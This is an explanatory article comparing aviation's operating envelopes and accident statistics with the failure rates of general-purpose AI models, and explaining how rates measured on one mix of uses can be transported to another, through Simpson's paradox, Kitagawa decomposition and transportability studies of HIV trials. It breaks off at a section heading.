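# Failure rates of general-purpose AI across different users and uses, and the missing operating envelope

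## What is an operating envelope, and why does a general-purpose AI model lack one?

An operating envelope is the stated range of conditions in which a manufacturer has shown that a system works safely and a regulator allows people to use it. Every airliner has one, but general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, do not. Their users decide what to do with them, including programming, schoolwork, legal letters, medical questions and companionship. A failure rate for such a model is an average over many different uses, so it is hard to tell what the rate means for one's own purposes without knowing which uses were included.

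### The flight envelope

The two main quantities in an aircraft's envelope are its speed and its load factor. The load factor is the aerodynamic force acting at right angles to the aircraft's long axis, divided by the aircraft's weight. In steady level flight it is 1, or "1 g". In a pull-up at 2 g, the wings carry twice the aircraft's weight and the passengers feel twice as heavy. When the load factor is negative, the force points downwards and anyone not wearing a seat belt rises out of their seat.

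Plot speed along the bottom of a chart and load factor up the side, and the permitted combinations form a closed shape, which engineers call the V-n diagram. The US rules for transport aircraft, which appear in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), require adequate strength at every combination on the boundary and inside it. The left-hand edge is a curve, because a slow wing stalls before it can generate much force. The top edge is the highest load factor that the designer has to allow for in a manoeuvre:

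n = 2.1 + 24,000 / (W + 10,000)

Here W is the maximum takeoff weight in pounds. The result may not be lower than 2.5 and need not be higher than 3.8. The formula gives exactly 2.5 at 50,000 pounds, so the 2.5 minimum applies to anything heavier. For an Airbus A320, at about 162,000 pounds, the formula gives 2.24, but the required value is 2.5. The bottom edge of the shape runs along −1.0 up to the design cruising speed, then rises in a straight line to zero at the design dive speed, which forms the right-hand edge.

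A load on this boundary is a limit load, the largest load the designer expects in service. The structure must carry it without harmful permanent deformation. The limit load multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 is the ultimate load, which the structure must carry for at least three seconds without failing. An airliner with a limit of 2.5 g must therefore survive 3.75 g, though its structure may be permanently bent.

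Speed has a similar margin. The maximum operating speed, which crews may not deliberately exceed, can be no higher than the design cruising speed, and it must be far enough below the dive speed that a crew is very unlikely to reach the dive speed by accident. One accepted way to calculate the gap is to assume that something upsets the aircraft at cruising speed, that it flies for 20 seconds on a path 7.5 degrees below its original one, and that the pilot then pulls up at 1.5 g. The dive speed must allow for the speed gained during the descent. Airbus' *High Load Event Reporting* similarly explains that operational limits define normal operations and that design margins beyond them cope with abnormal loads.

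The limits in the V-n diagram also depend on the pilot handling the aircraft in the expected way. Even below the design manoeuvring speed, repeated large control inputs in one axis, or full inputs in several axes at once, can endanger the structure. The US regulator, the FAA, amended its standards because some pilots might think they can move the controls as they like below that speed.

Besides limits on speed and load factor, the manufacturer must establish limits on weight and centre of gravity, the extremes of altitude and air temperature, the minimum crew, and the kinds of operation for which the aircraft is eligible. Pilots of some aircraft must not deliberately fly into icing conditions that the aircraft's certificate doesn't cover, and must leave such conditions if they encounter them. All these limits go into a flight manual, which the FAA approves and which is specific to a make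 and model, usually by serial number. The eCFR's *Civil aircraft flight manual, marking, and placard requirements* prohibits anyone from operating a civil aircraft without complying with the manual's limitations, with a narrow exception for some helicopters taking off or landing over water.

A runway may be hotter or higher than any in the manual's performance data. For airline weight limits, the rules in the eCFR let operators interpolate, or calculate the effect of the variable that differs, provided the result is substantially as accurate as a direct test. Aviation therefore does apply test results to untested conditions, but it uses known variables and has a standard of accuracy to meet.

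### What the limits do for an accident rate

An airline accident rate divides accidents by flights or flight hours. Because of the envelope, almost all of those flights stayed within known limits or very close to them. Recorded data support this fairly well. Rustenburg, Skinn and Tipps (2002), in *Statistical Loads Data for the Airbus A-320 Aircraft in Commercial Operations*, analysed 10,066 flights by 56 aircraft of one US airline, about 30,800 hours. The largest gust load added 1.0 g to the normal 1 g, for a total of 2.0 g. That is well below the 2.5 g limit, but it occurred during an approach, and the required manoeuvring limit with the flaps out is only 2.0 g. Many flights came close to the speed limit or slightly exceeded it, and the excursions that the researchers checked lasted several seconds, during or near the end of the descent.

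The A320 is an easy case because its flight-control computers are designed to keep it within its structural limits whatever the pilot does. One airline's flights in one type of aircraft are also weak evidence of how closely crews elsewhere keep to their manuals. Still, someone who reads an accident rate for this kind of service knows what sort of flying it covers.

That stops being true when the same airframe is put to different work. Rokhsaz, Kliment and Rollins (2026), in *Flight Loads and Airframe Usage Analysis of Next-Generation Airtankers*, studied sixteen BAe-146 and RJ-85 airliners that two companies fly as tankers, dropping retardant on forest fires. Their load limits were the ordinary ones for the type, −1.0 to +2.5 g with the flaps in and 0 to +2.0 g with the flaps out. Across roughly 10,000 flight recordings, the tankers went past the flaps-out limit in several cases, mostly during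 the drop. Loads from manoeuvring were also far more frequent than in civil transport. The Forest Service began requiring operators to record firefighting loads after two earlier heavy tankers suffered structural failures in flight and US accident investigators recommended inspection programmes that took account of those loads.

An accident rate from these aircraft's passenger service would have been a poor guide to their safety in their later use. But because the aircraft's limits were written down, the researchers could see that the use had changed, and could identify where in the flight the aircraft exceeded those limits and by how much.

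### Some terms

In standard engineering usage, a system fails when it can no longer perform a required function, or cannot perform it within specified limits. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) takes this definition from an international vocabulary of software engineering. It assumes that someone has specified the function and its limits. For a chatbot, whoever counts the failures usually has to define them. They might count factual errors, advice that could injure someone, or refusals of reasonable requests, and each definition gives a different count from the same transcripts.

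A failure rate is the number of failures, under a stated definition, divided by the amount of use in which they could have occurred. This amount of use, called exposure, can be measured in flights, flight hours, miles, messages, conversations or users. Suppose 500 people ask a model 10,000 questions about medicines, and it gives 3 dangerous answers. Its failure rate is 0.3 per 1,000 questions, or 6 per 1,000 users. Both figures are correct, but quoting either without its unit can mislead readers.

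A stratum is a group of similar uses or users for which a separate failure rate is calculated, such as coding requests from professional programmers. The use mix is the share of total use that comes from each kind of user, task and setting. For example, a hypothetical model fails on 1 in 1,000 coding requests and 10 in 1,000 health questions. If 90% of its use is coding and 10% is health, its overall failure rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.9 per 1,000. If a clinic uses the same model for 10% coding and 90% health, the overall rate is 9.1 per 1,000, even though the model hasn't changed. In this example, the first set of shares is the source mix, on which the failure rate was measured, and the clinic's is the target mix, for which someone wants a rate.

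The equivalent of an operating envelope for driverless vehicles is the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which an automated driving system is designed to function. An ODD might cover mapped streets in one city, up to a certain speed, except in heavy snow. The developer has to specify those conditions, and the system has to keep to them.

### A model without a stated range

An aircraft designer can pick points on and inside the V-n diagram and check them. Doing the same for a general-purpose model would require deciding what the axes are. The model's input is free text, often with images or documents attached. Many models can also run programs, search the web or send messages, so a failure can have consequences well beyond bad text. Two requests that differ by a word may need quite different answers. There is no agreed measure of distance between requests, so it is unclear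 what interpolating between two tested requests would mean.

Users also choose what to use the model for. Developers publish lists of prohibited uses and test results on selected tasks, but neither amounts to a tested range of conditions. A prohibited-use list records what the developer does not want people to do, not where the model works well. The policy will forbid writing malicious software even though the model might do it very competently, and may permit help with a tenancy dispute in a language the developer barely tested. The limits in an aircraft manual, by contrast, come from conditions in which somebody has demonstrated compliance.

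When the current chatbots were still new, Khlaaf argued in a paper for the security company Trail of Bits that most assessments of algorithms audit a system's general properties without considering its operational envelope. General models have no such envelope, and Khlaaf argued that this makes their risk "intractable" to evaluate because they have too many applications. Khlaaf proposed borrowing the operational design domain (ODD) from automated driving.

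McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), of the University of York, make much the same complaint in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, which compares the safety frameworks of AI developers with older engineering practice. Traditional safety engineers assess a product in the setting where people will use it. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on its force because it handles frail people, while for the same robot in a factory the main precaution may be a way for maintenance staff to switch off its autonomy before they start work. Even a car part is hard to assess without knowing how it will be used. One of the three had advised on a flat electric motor that carmakers might fit at each wheel, only at the back, or in other layouts. Covering all the possibilities was harder than analysing one actual design, even though a car has a limited number of places for a motor.

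McDermid and colleagues note that targets for unsafe failures in traditional engineering can be one in a million operations or hours, or lower. In tests of language models, jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards, have succeeded in tens of percent of attempts. They say that how bad this is depends on the context of use, which the developers' frameworks mostly leave out. The two rates also aren't directly comparable, because one is per deliberate attack and the other is per operation or hour of ordinary use.

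Some safety assessments can arguably leave out context. If a model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, it cannot do so in any setting, and nobody needs to know who uses it or for what. Developers' tests for the most severe dangers often aim at this kind of conclusion. But the conclusion is only as good as the testers' ability to draw out what the model can do, and McDermid and colleagues doubt that the argument can be strong without a full understanding of the model. The argument also doesn't apply to everyday failures that a model is plainly capable of, for which assessors need to know how often they happen and to whom.

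Khlaaf's deeper objection is to hardware-style failure rates themselves. Hardware parts fail at random, from wear or radiation, so engineers can measure a mean time between failures. Software failures are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause in the design and stop only when someone changes the design. Khlaaf concludes that treating them as random is technically infeasible and does little to uncover the faults. This seems right about uncovering faults, but counting failures can still be useful. A systematic fault causes a failure when particular circumstances trigger it, and a chatbot's users create most of those circumstances. The failure count therefore describes the model together with its users, and it may change when the users do.

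Suppose a developer tests a model on 100,000 coding requests, counts a failure whenever the code does not do what the programmer asked, and finds one failure per 1,000 requests. A salesperson quotes this figure to a charity that is considering the model for its text service for people in distress. Conversations on that service may run for an hour, and the failure the charity fears is a reply that misses or deepens someone's intention to end their life. Can the charity learn anything about its own service from the developer's figure? If not, what else would it need to know to work out its own failure rate from the developer's measurements?

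## How does aviation compare accident rates across different kinds of flying?

An accident rate for scheduled airlines is little use to someone who sprays crops from a small aeroplane, so regulators, manufacturers and trade bodies publish separate rates for different kinds of flying. They also break accidents down by phase of flight, region and operator.

### Types of operation

US accident statistics group flights by the part of the federal regulations that governs them. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, defines these groups in its accident tables, the *Statistical Reviews*. Part 121 covers airline flights in passenger aeroplanes with more than nine seats or cargo aeroplanes with a payload capacity above 7,500 pounds. Part 135 covers commuter flights in smaller aircraft and on-demand flights such as charters. General aviation covers almost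 all other civil flying. In the NTSB's *Summary of US Civil Aviation Accidents for Calendar Year 2019*, this group includes aircraft from powered parachutes to jets, and some commercial work.

The major US airlines had no deaths on board their scheduled flights in 2024, so their fatal accident rate was 0.0 per 100,000 flight hours. General aviation had 300 deaths on board and a rate of 0.721. Both figures come from the National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes*. The FAA's *General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025) gives a slightly lower estimate of 0.68 for general aviation in the fiscal year.

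*Overall Accident Data*, from the aircraft owners' and pilots' association AOPA, breaks down accidents within general aviation, although it includes some Part 135 flights that the NTSB counts separately. The crop sprayers' trade association, NAAA, calculates its own rate from the FAA's survey of flying hours in *FAA 2024 General Aviation Activity Surveys Released with Hours Flown by Ag*. The NTSB's *Safety and Industry Data Improvements for Part 135 Operations* (2024) reviewed 116 fatal and 460 non-fatal Part 135 accidents from 2010 to 2022. The Part 135 rates varied from year to year but stayed above the airlines' rate.

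| Kind of US flying | Year | Accidents per 100,000 hours | Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major airlines, scheduled | 2024 | – | 0.0 | National Safety Council |
| General aviation, all | 2024 | – | 0.721 | National Safety Council |
| Non-commercial aeroplanes | 2023 | about 4.3 | about 0.71 | calculated from AOPA |
| Commercial aeroplanes, including small charter and crop spraying | 2023 | 1.62 | 0.33 | AOPA |
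| Non-commercial helicopters | 2023 | 4.86 | 0.69 | AOPA |
| Commercial helicopters | 2023 | 2.66 | 0.55 | AOPA |
| Agricultural flying | 2024 | 5.69 | 1.37 | NAAA |
| Helicopter air ambulances | 2022 | 1.6 or 2.1 | – | NTSB |

The general aviation average understates the risk for crop sprayers, whose fatal accident rate is about twice as high. The NTSB also calculates a separate rate for personal flying, as in its *Summary of US Civil Aviation Accidents for Calendar Year 2018*.

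The airlines' zero covers only one year and doesn't mean the risk was zero. In January 2025 a PSA Airlines jet collided with an army helicopter near Washington, and all 64 people on the jet died. Worldwide figures give a better estimate of the gap. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), which covers jets heavier than 60,000 pounds, lists three fatal accidents in 78.3 million flight hours in 2025. That is about 0.004 per 100,000 hours, so the US general aviation rate is well over a hundred times higher.

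An accident rate reflects the kind of flying as well as the people doing it, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean worse pilots or management. The NTSB points out that air ambulance crews may have to fly at night, in bad weather, to places they don't know. Many operators in Alaska serve remote areas that lack weather reporting and other infrastructure.

### Phases of flight

Boeing also sorts the 31 fatal accidents from 2016 to 2025 by phase of flight and gives the share of flying time spent in each phase.

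| Phase | Fatal accidents | Share of fatal accidents | Share of deaths on board | Share of flight time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing, loading, parked or under tow | 2 | 6% | 0% | – |
| Takeoff | 5 | 16% | 16% | 1% |
| Initial climb | 2 | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Climb | 3 | 10% | 31% | 14% |
| Cruise | 3 | 10% | 6% | 57% |
| Descent | 1 | 3% | 6% | 11% |
| Initial approach | 0 | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Final approach | 4 | 13% | 15% | 3% |
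| Landing | 11 | 35% | 24% | 1% |

Comparing the danger of different phases of flight requires each phase's share of flight time as well as its share of accidents. Climb and cruise had three fatal accidents each, but cruise lasts about four times as long, so climb had the higher rate per minute. Landing had 35% of the fatal accidents in about 1% of the time, which makes it roughly 200 times as dangerous per minute as cruise. That multiple is very rough, because the 1% is rounded and could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, and because cruise had only three fatal accidents.

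The three accidents in climb killed 347 people on board, while the eleven landing accidents killed 270. Someone who wants to prevent deaths might therefore set different priorities from someone who wants to prevent fatal accidents.

The time shares are estimates for a flight of an hour and a half, and they don't apply to flights of other lengths. The jets in Boeing's statistics made 33.1 million departures in 2025, and their average flight lasted nearly 2.4 hours. If all the time beyond an hour and a half is cruise, cruise takes up about 73% of an average flight and about 94% of a ten-hour one.

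An accident may happen in a later phase of flight than the one in which the trouble began. In December 2025, part of an Aerosucre cargo jet's landing gear failed after takeoff, and the jet had to land in Barranquilla, Colombia. Boeing's list puts this accident under landing.

### Flights or hours?

Dividing by flights and dividing by hours can give quite different comparisons. The two are related by a simple formula:

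accidents per hour = accidents per flight ÷ average hours per flight

Suppose two airlines each have one accident per million flights, but one airline's flights last an hour and the other's last ten. The short-haul airline has one accident per million hours, and the long-haul airline has 0.1. A passenger taking a single flight runs the same risk on either airline. But a flight attendant who works 900 hours a year would take 900 short flights or 90 long ones, so their yearly risk would be ten times higher on the short-haul airline.

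Real comparisons also depend on whether accidents are counted per departure or per hour. Flight Safety Foundation's *Absolute Zero* compared US commuter flights with scheduled airline flights, using preliminary NTSB figures from around 2011. Commuter flights had 0.714 accidents per 100,000 departures and airline flights had 0.314, so the commuter rate was 2.3 times as high. Per 100,000 hours, the rates were 1.303 and 0.162, so the commuter rate was eight times as high. The difference is larger per hour because commuter flights were shorter. They averaged about 33 minutes, compared with a little over 1.9 hours for airline flights, so commuter aircraft took off and landed about three and a half times as often per hour of flying.

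Boeing calculates accident rates per departure because accidents correlate more strongly with departures than with flight hours, the number of aircraft in service, or passenger or freight miles. Of the 31 fatal accidents, 28 happened outside cruise, which fits this pattern because long and short flights alike have one takeoff and one landing. An average flight spends about 1.7 hours in cruise, which accounts for about a tenth of its risk, so each further hour would add about 6%. On that estimate, a ten-hour flight carries about 40% more risk than an average flight, but only about a third as much risk per hour. Departures are therefore a better unit than flight hours for comparing fatal jet accidents, though a long-haul airline will look slightly worse per flight because of its extra time in cruise.

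Other publishers use different units. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Statistical summary* (2025) reports 3.0 accidents per 100,000 aircraft movements for 2024. A flight normally counts as two movements, a takeoff and a landing, so the rate per flight would be about twice as high. Likewise, whether to measure a chatbot's failures per message, per conversation or per user depends on which count the failures tend to rise with.

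### Regions and operators

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), a trade body for airlines, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. The rate was 7.86 per million for airlines based in Africa and 0.16 for those based in North Asia. IATA assigns each accident to the region where the airline is registered, so an African airline's accident in Europe counts towards Africa's rate.

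IATA member airlines had 0.72 accidents per million flights, and other airlines had 3.09, more than four times as many. Airlines on the registry of IATA's safety audit had a rate of 0.98, compared with 2.55 for the rest.

Differences in aircraft explain part of the gap between members and non-members. Jets had 1.03 accidents per million flights in 2025, while turboprops, which are propeller aircraft with turbine engines, had 4.08. The published rates imply that members had 21 accidents in about 29 million flights, and non-members had 30 in about 9.7 million. Turboprops made about 3.7 million flights. If non-members had flown all of these, and only engine type affected the risk, non-members would have had about 2.2 accidents per million flights and members 1.03. Even in this extreme case, the gap would be only about half the actual one.

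The age of the jets might explain some of the remaining difference. In Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents*, the newest generation of jets has a ten-year average of 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, against 0.14 for the generation before. Airbus attributes this largely to protective flight-control computers like the A320's. But airlines that can afford newer jets may also spend more on training and fly to better airports, which could lower their accident rates too. Airbus also has an interest in the comparison, as its aircraft made 79% of the newest generation's flights in 2025.

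Accident risk also depends on the route. IATA found that airport facilities, such as runway surfaces and rigid obstacles near the runway, contributed to 16% of accidents in 2025. A passenger flying to an airport with such problems may gain less from choosing a member airline than the averages suggest.

Selection probably matters too. Airlines decide whether to apply for membership, and the well-run ones are more likely to pass the audit, so the lower rate among members is weak evidence of how joining would affect an airline with a poor record. There is a hint of this in the published rates, which imply that audited airlines had 30 accidents. If all the members were on the audit registry, audited non-members had nine of those accidents in only about 1.5 million flights. That is about six per million, more than double the rate of the unaudited airlines. Nine accidents in one year are too few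 to prove much, and some members may not be on the registry, but the figures don't suggest that passing the audit is enough to bring an airline's rate down to that of the members.

The members' rate of 0.72 is a sound description of their flying in 2025, but it does not measure the effect of membership. It is not a reliable forecast either, since their rate was 1.11 the year before.

### What the comparisons depend on

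Aviation can compare accident rates across different kinds of flying because it has common categories. A joint team from industry, regulators and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains shared definitions of accident types and flight phases. Flights are also fairly easy to sort, because each has a recorded beginning and end and normally follows one set of rules throughout. A conversation with a chatbot is harder to sort because it can move from homework to a medical worry halfway through.

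Even so, the publishers don't count the same accidents. Boeing counts 67 deaths on board in 2025 and IATA counts 394. Most of the difference comes from Air India Flight 171, which crashed shortly after takeoff in June and killed 241 people on board. Boeing and Airbus left the crash out because investigators had not yet classified it. If Boeing includes it, the ten-year total of deaths on board during takeoff and initial climb will more than double, from 194 to 435.

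Less serious accidents raise similar problems. Turbulence was the most common category in Flight Safety Foundation's airliner accident data, averaging 22.6 accidents a year from 2020 to 2024 (*2025 Safety Report*, 2026). Boeing's count excludes non-fatal turbulence injuries and averaged only about 31 accidents of all kinds a year over the past decade. IATA counts an accident if the damage exceeds $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's insured hull value, whichever is lower. It hasn't adjusted the $1 million for inflation since 2005, so milder accidents now qualify.

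Accident rates can also change when regulators redefine the categories, even if no aircraft becomes safer or more dangerous. In March 1997, US regulators moved scheduled aircraft with 10 to 30 seats from Part 135 to Part 121, which could have changed both the commuter and airline rates. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics warns that this move makes earlier and later rates hard to compare.

Using few categories also helps, because most of them then contain many flights. Finer categories often have too few accidents to give stable rates. For example, IATA splits its eight regions into jets and turboprops. Turboprops from the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, had an accident rate of zero in 2024 and 64.86 per million flights in 2025, when they had four accidents in about 62,000 flights. Airbus uses ten-year averages because a single year may not reflect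 the long-term trend, but such averages respond slowly when the flying itself changes.

The weakest part of the system is its measure of how much flying is done outside the airlines. Airlines must report their flying, but the FAA estimates hours for general aviation and on-demand Part 135 flights from a voluntary survey. Both methods cover helicopter air ambulances, because Congress also requires their operators to report hours to the FAA. For 2022, operators reported 518,251 hours, while the survey estimate was 679,997. The 11 accidents that year give a rate of 2.1 per 100,000 hours using the reported hours and 1.6 using the survey estimate. For 2021, the survey estimate was about 40% higher than the reported hours. The NTSB thinks either source, or both, could be inaccurate.

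Sometimes an accident rate cannot be calculated because the number of hours flown is not available. Transport Canada's *Canadian Privately-Registered Aircraft (CRA) Accident Rates for Aircraft Operating Under CARs* lists 161 accidents for 2024 but gives no rate, because it has no hours flown for any year after 2021. In the US, about 30% of Part 135 certificate holders are operators with only one pilot, or only one pilot qualified to be in command. They are subject to the lightest rules and oversight of any Part 135 operators, so their accident rate would be especially useful to a regulator. The NTSB found five accidents from 2010 to 2022 that probably involved such operators, but it could not calculate a rate because the FAA's survey does not report their hours separately.

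## When does a failure rate measured on one mix of uses hold for another?

In 2025, airlines outside IATA had more accidents per flight than its members. Part of the gap may have come from flying more turboprops, and part from having more accidents in the same type of aircraft. Any gap between two overall failure rates can be split this way, into a difference in the mix of uses and a difference in failure rates within the same kind of use. Anyone applying a rate measured on one mix of uses to another has to account for both.

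### Splitting a gap into mix and rates

An overall failure rate is the sum, over all strata, of each stratum's share of use multiplied by its failure rate. Suppose two companies use different models, and their tasks are either easy or hard:

| | Share of tasks that are hard | Failures per 1,000 easy tasks | Failures per 1,000 hard tasks | Overall failures per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 1 | 50 | 25.5 |
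| Model B | 10% | 2 | 60 | 7.8 |

Model A is better at both kinds of task, but its overall failure rate is more than three times as high because a much larger share of its tasks are hard. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The reversal disappears when both models get the same mix. If 50% of the tasks were hard, A would fail 25.5 times per 1,000 and B 31 times. If 10% were hard, A would fail 5.9 times per 1,000 and B 7.8 times.

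In 1955 the sociologist and demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to split such a gap:

mix part = sum over strata of (A's share − B's share) × the average of the two rates

rate part = sum over strata of (A's rate − B's rate) × the average of the two shares

Here the hard tasks add 0.4 × 55, or 22, to the mix part, and the easy tasks add −0.4 × 1.5, or −0.6, for a total of 21.4. The rate part is −10 × 0.3 for the hard tasks plus −1 × 0.7 for the easy ones, or −3.7. A's harder work raises its failure rate relative to B's by 21.4 per 1,000, and its better performance lowers it by 3.7, which leaves the gap of 17.7.

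The exact split depends on a convention. Kitagawa's formula uses averages, but valuing the difference in mix at B's rates would give 23.2, and using A's rates would give 19.6. Economists often use the Oaxaca-Blinder regression method for the same purpose. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, show that the two methods overlap only in special circumstances, so their results aren't interchangeable.

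The rate part can include unrecorded differences in mix as well as differences in quality between the models. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, which applies the regression method to ethnic and gender gaps in the UK, makes a similar point about the part of a gap that measured characteristics don't explain. The hypothetical model fails on 1 in 1,000 coding requests and 10 in 1,000 health questions. Suppose half of those health questions were simple, with 5 failures per 1,000, and half were complicated, with 15. If 90% of a clinic's health questions are complicated, its failure rate on health questions is 14 per 1,000. An analyst whose only label is "health" would see a difference in rates, even though the model is the same and only the mix has changed. If 90% of the clinic's requests are health questions and 10% are coding, its overall rate would be 12.7 per 1,000, not the 9.1 calculated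 from the broad labels.

Model A would beat model B on any shared mix, but real models often have different strengths. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) ranked open-weight models, which anyone can download, on separate categories of English test questions. The median model's best and worst ranks were five places apart across subjects and three apart across skills. When models have different strengths, the mix can determine which one is better. For example, model C might fail on 1 in 1,000 easy tasks and 60 in 1,000 hard ones, while model D fails on 3 and 50. C would then have the lower overall failure rate only if less than a sixth of the tasks were hard.

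An average can also hide a change in a single model. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) tested whether training language models to be less biased about one attribute affected their bias about others. It found no such effect across all contexts combined, but in ambiguous contexts bias got significantly worse for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

### The conditions for transport

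To transport a failure rate from one mix of uses (the source) to another (the target), an analyst takes the failure rate for each kind of use in the source and weights it by that use's share of the target. There are several ways to do this calculation, but all of them require the same three conditions. The same events must count as failures in both mixes, measured against the same kind of exposure. Each kind of use must have the same failure rate in both. And every kind of use in the target must also occur in the source (overlap).

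A developer's failure rate for coding doesn't meet these conditions for the charity that runs a text service for people in distress. The rate measures faulty code, which isn't the failure the charity fears, and the developer's tests included no conversations like the charity's. Even if the charity knew its own mix of uses exactly, it would have no relevant rates to apply to that mix.

*Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods* (Frattini, Torkar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where transport is more promising. The example is an experiment measuring how much AI assistance helps people find defects when reviewing code. Students are easier to recruit than senior engineers, and AI may help them more, so an experiment made up mostly of students would overstate the benefit in industry. In a simulation with a true average benefit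 of 16.7 on a performance scale, the plain experimental average was far too high, while the estimates from two transport methods centred near the true value. But only experience altered the benefit in the simulation, so by design the benefit at each level of experience was the same in the experiment as in industry. The paper also notes that if the experiment had no senior engineers, no statistical method could recover the benefit for them.

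Most research on transport concerns treatment effects, which are differences between two outcomes. A failure rate is a level, and transporting it requires a stronger assumption. Suppose reviewers at one company miss 50% of defects without AI and 40% with it, while at a company with more obscure code they miss 80% and 70%. The benefit is 10 percentage points at both companies, but the failure rate with AI rises from 40% to 70%. Lee, Ghosh and Yang (2022), in *Transporting survival of an HIV clinical trial to the external target populations*, draw the same distinction for patients. Researchers can transport a drug's benefit if similar patients gain equally from it in both populations. To transport the survival rates themselves, they also have to assume that similar patients survive equally often in both.

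### Which differences block transport?

Whether two populations have the same rates within strata depends on why the populations differ. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) developed a way to work this out in *External Validity*. In their main example, a randomised trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment at each age, and researchers want to know the effect in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond the same way to the treatment in both cities, the researchers can weight each age's effect by the share of New Yorkers of that age and add up the results.

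Pearl and Bareinboim draw such assumptions as a diagram, with arrows from causes to effects. An extra node, S, stands for whatever makes the two populations different. A simple version of this example is:

S → age → outcome ← treatment

The arrow from S to age means the cities have different age distributions. The absence of an arrow from S directly to the outcome means the cities don't differ in any other way that affects it. Once the researchers know a patient's age and treatment, also knowing the city doesn't help them predict the outcome, so adjusting for age is enough.

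Now suppose New York's air is worse, which changes how people respond to the treatment. If nobody has measured air quality, the diagram needs an arrow directly from S to the outcome, and adjusting for age no longer gives the right answer. The researchers would have to measure air quality and adjust for it too, or learn the effect from New York's own data. A difference in how readily people seek treatment would not cause this problem, because the trial assigned treatment at random.

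Adjusting for the wrong thing can make an estimate worse. Suppose the researchers know people's language skills but not their ages, and skills are only a stand-in for age. If the two cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers just learn language earlier, the Los Angeles result applies without adjustment. If New Yorkers have different skills because they are older, some adjustment is necessary. The researchers can't tell from their data which case applies, because they haven't recorded age. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that transportability is "a causal, not statistical notion".

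An AI developer could make the same mistake with prompt length. Suppose a model fails on 20 per 1,000 long prompts and 5 per 1,000 short ones, because harder tasks tend to need longer prompts. If 20% of prompts are long, it fails on 8 per 1,000 overall. Another company has the same tasks, but its software adds a page of harmless standard text to most prompts, so 80% of them are long. Adjusting for length would predict 17 failures per 1,000, but the true rate is still 8.

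Characteristics that the treatment itself changes need different weights. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of a biological marker on the path between a drug and a disease, where the right weights are how often each marker value occurs in the target population under that treatment. For a chatbot, conversation length is similar. A model that gives poor first answers may cause longer conversations, so the share of long conversations under an old model may be the wrong weight for a new one.

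### What data can check

Overlap is the easiest condition to check. An analyst can list the strata in the target mix and count the source cases in each, though this only covers recorded characteristics. Extreme weights are also a sign of thin overlap. If a stratum makes up 40% of the target but 0.1% of the source, each source case in it gets a weight of 400.

People can check whether two failure rates use the same definition of failure by reading how failures were counted for each, or by having the same graders label a sample from both mixes of uses. Yang, Gamalo and Fu (2026), in *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML*, describe evidence that matching measurements matter. The RCT-DUPLICATE project used US insurance claims to imitate 32 randomised trials. For the 16 trials that the claims data could imitate closely, the claims results and trial results had a correlation of 0.93. For the other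 16, where the data lacked some element of the trial, the correlation was 0.53. The analysts made this comparison after the fact, so it is only suggestive.

The assumption that failure rates are equal within strata is the hardest to check. Yang and colleagues explain that analysts can see and adjust for differences in measured characteristics, but can't detect a difference in outcomes between otherwise similar people without outcome data from both populations. Lee and colleagues call the corresponding assumption in their study plausible but "not verifiable". An analyst could check a sample from the target for failures, but if failures are rare, the sample must be large. Someone who checks 3,000 conversations and finds no failures can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. They have then also measured the target directly, so they have less need to transport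 a rate from another mix of uses.

### Evidence from an HIV trial

ACTG 175 was a randomised trial of HIV drugs in US patients at an intermediate stage of the disease. Lee and colleagues compared 522 patients who took zidovudine plus didanosine with 532 who took zidovudine alone. They measured the share of each group that went two years without dying, developing AIDS or losing more than half of their CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV attacks. The combination raised this share by 13 percentage points.

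They then estimated the benefit for other patients, adjusting for characteristics such as CD4 count, age and sex. For US patients at an early stage, whose average CD4 count was 546 compared with 351 in the trial, the estimated gain was 7 to 10 points. Patients in Thailand and southern Ethiopia were sicker, and their estimated gains were larger than the trial's, at about 16 or 17 points in Thailand. This pattern is consistent with other evidence that the combination helps high-risk patients more.

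The size of the adjustment is less certain. The US estimate was 7 points under a standard survival model, but the trial data appeared to violate that model's central assumption. Under a more flexible model, the estimate was 10 points. Switching models therefore changed the estimate by 3 points, as much as moving from the trial to the new population did under the flexible model.

The trial also included few patients with high or low CD4 counts. About 52% of the US early-stage patients had counts above 500, but only about 111 trial patients did. About 52% of the Thai patients had counts of 200 or less, compared with about 93 people in the trial. The estimates for these two populations therefore depend heavily on roughly a hundred trial patients each. The researchers also had no individual records for Thailand and Ethiopia, so they simulated patients from published summaries.

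*Transporting Trial Evidence Under Posterior Drift and Possible Hidden Confounding* (2026) dealt with overlap by narrowing both the trial group and the target cohort. The target was a cohort of US women with HIV or at risk of it, so the paper used only the 367 women from the ACTG 175 trial. It also dropped women in the cohort with CD4 counts of 800 or more, because the trial had nobody in that range. These exclusions make the estimate easier to defend, but the estimate no longer covers the whole cohort.

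None of these studies could compare its estimate with a randomised trial in the target population. They show that adjusting for measured differences can move an estimate by several points, but not whether the adjusted estimate is closer to the truth.

### Evidence from 680 replications

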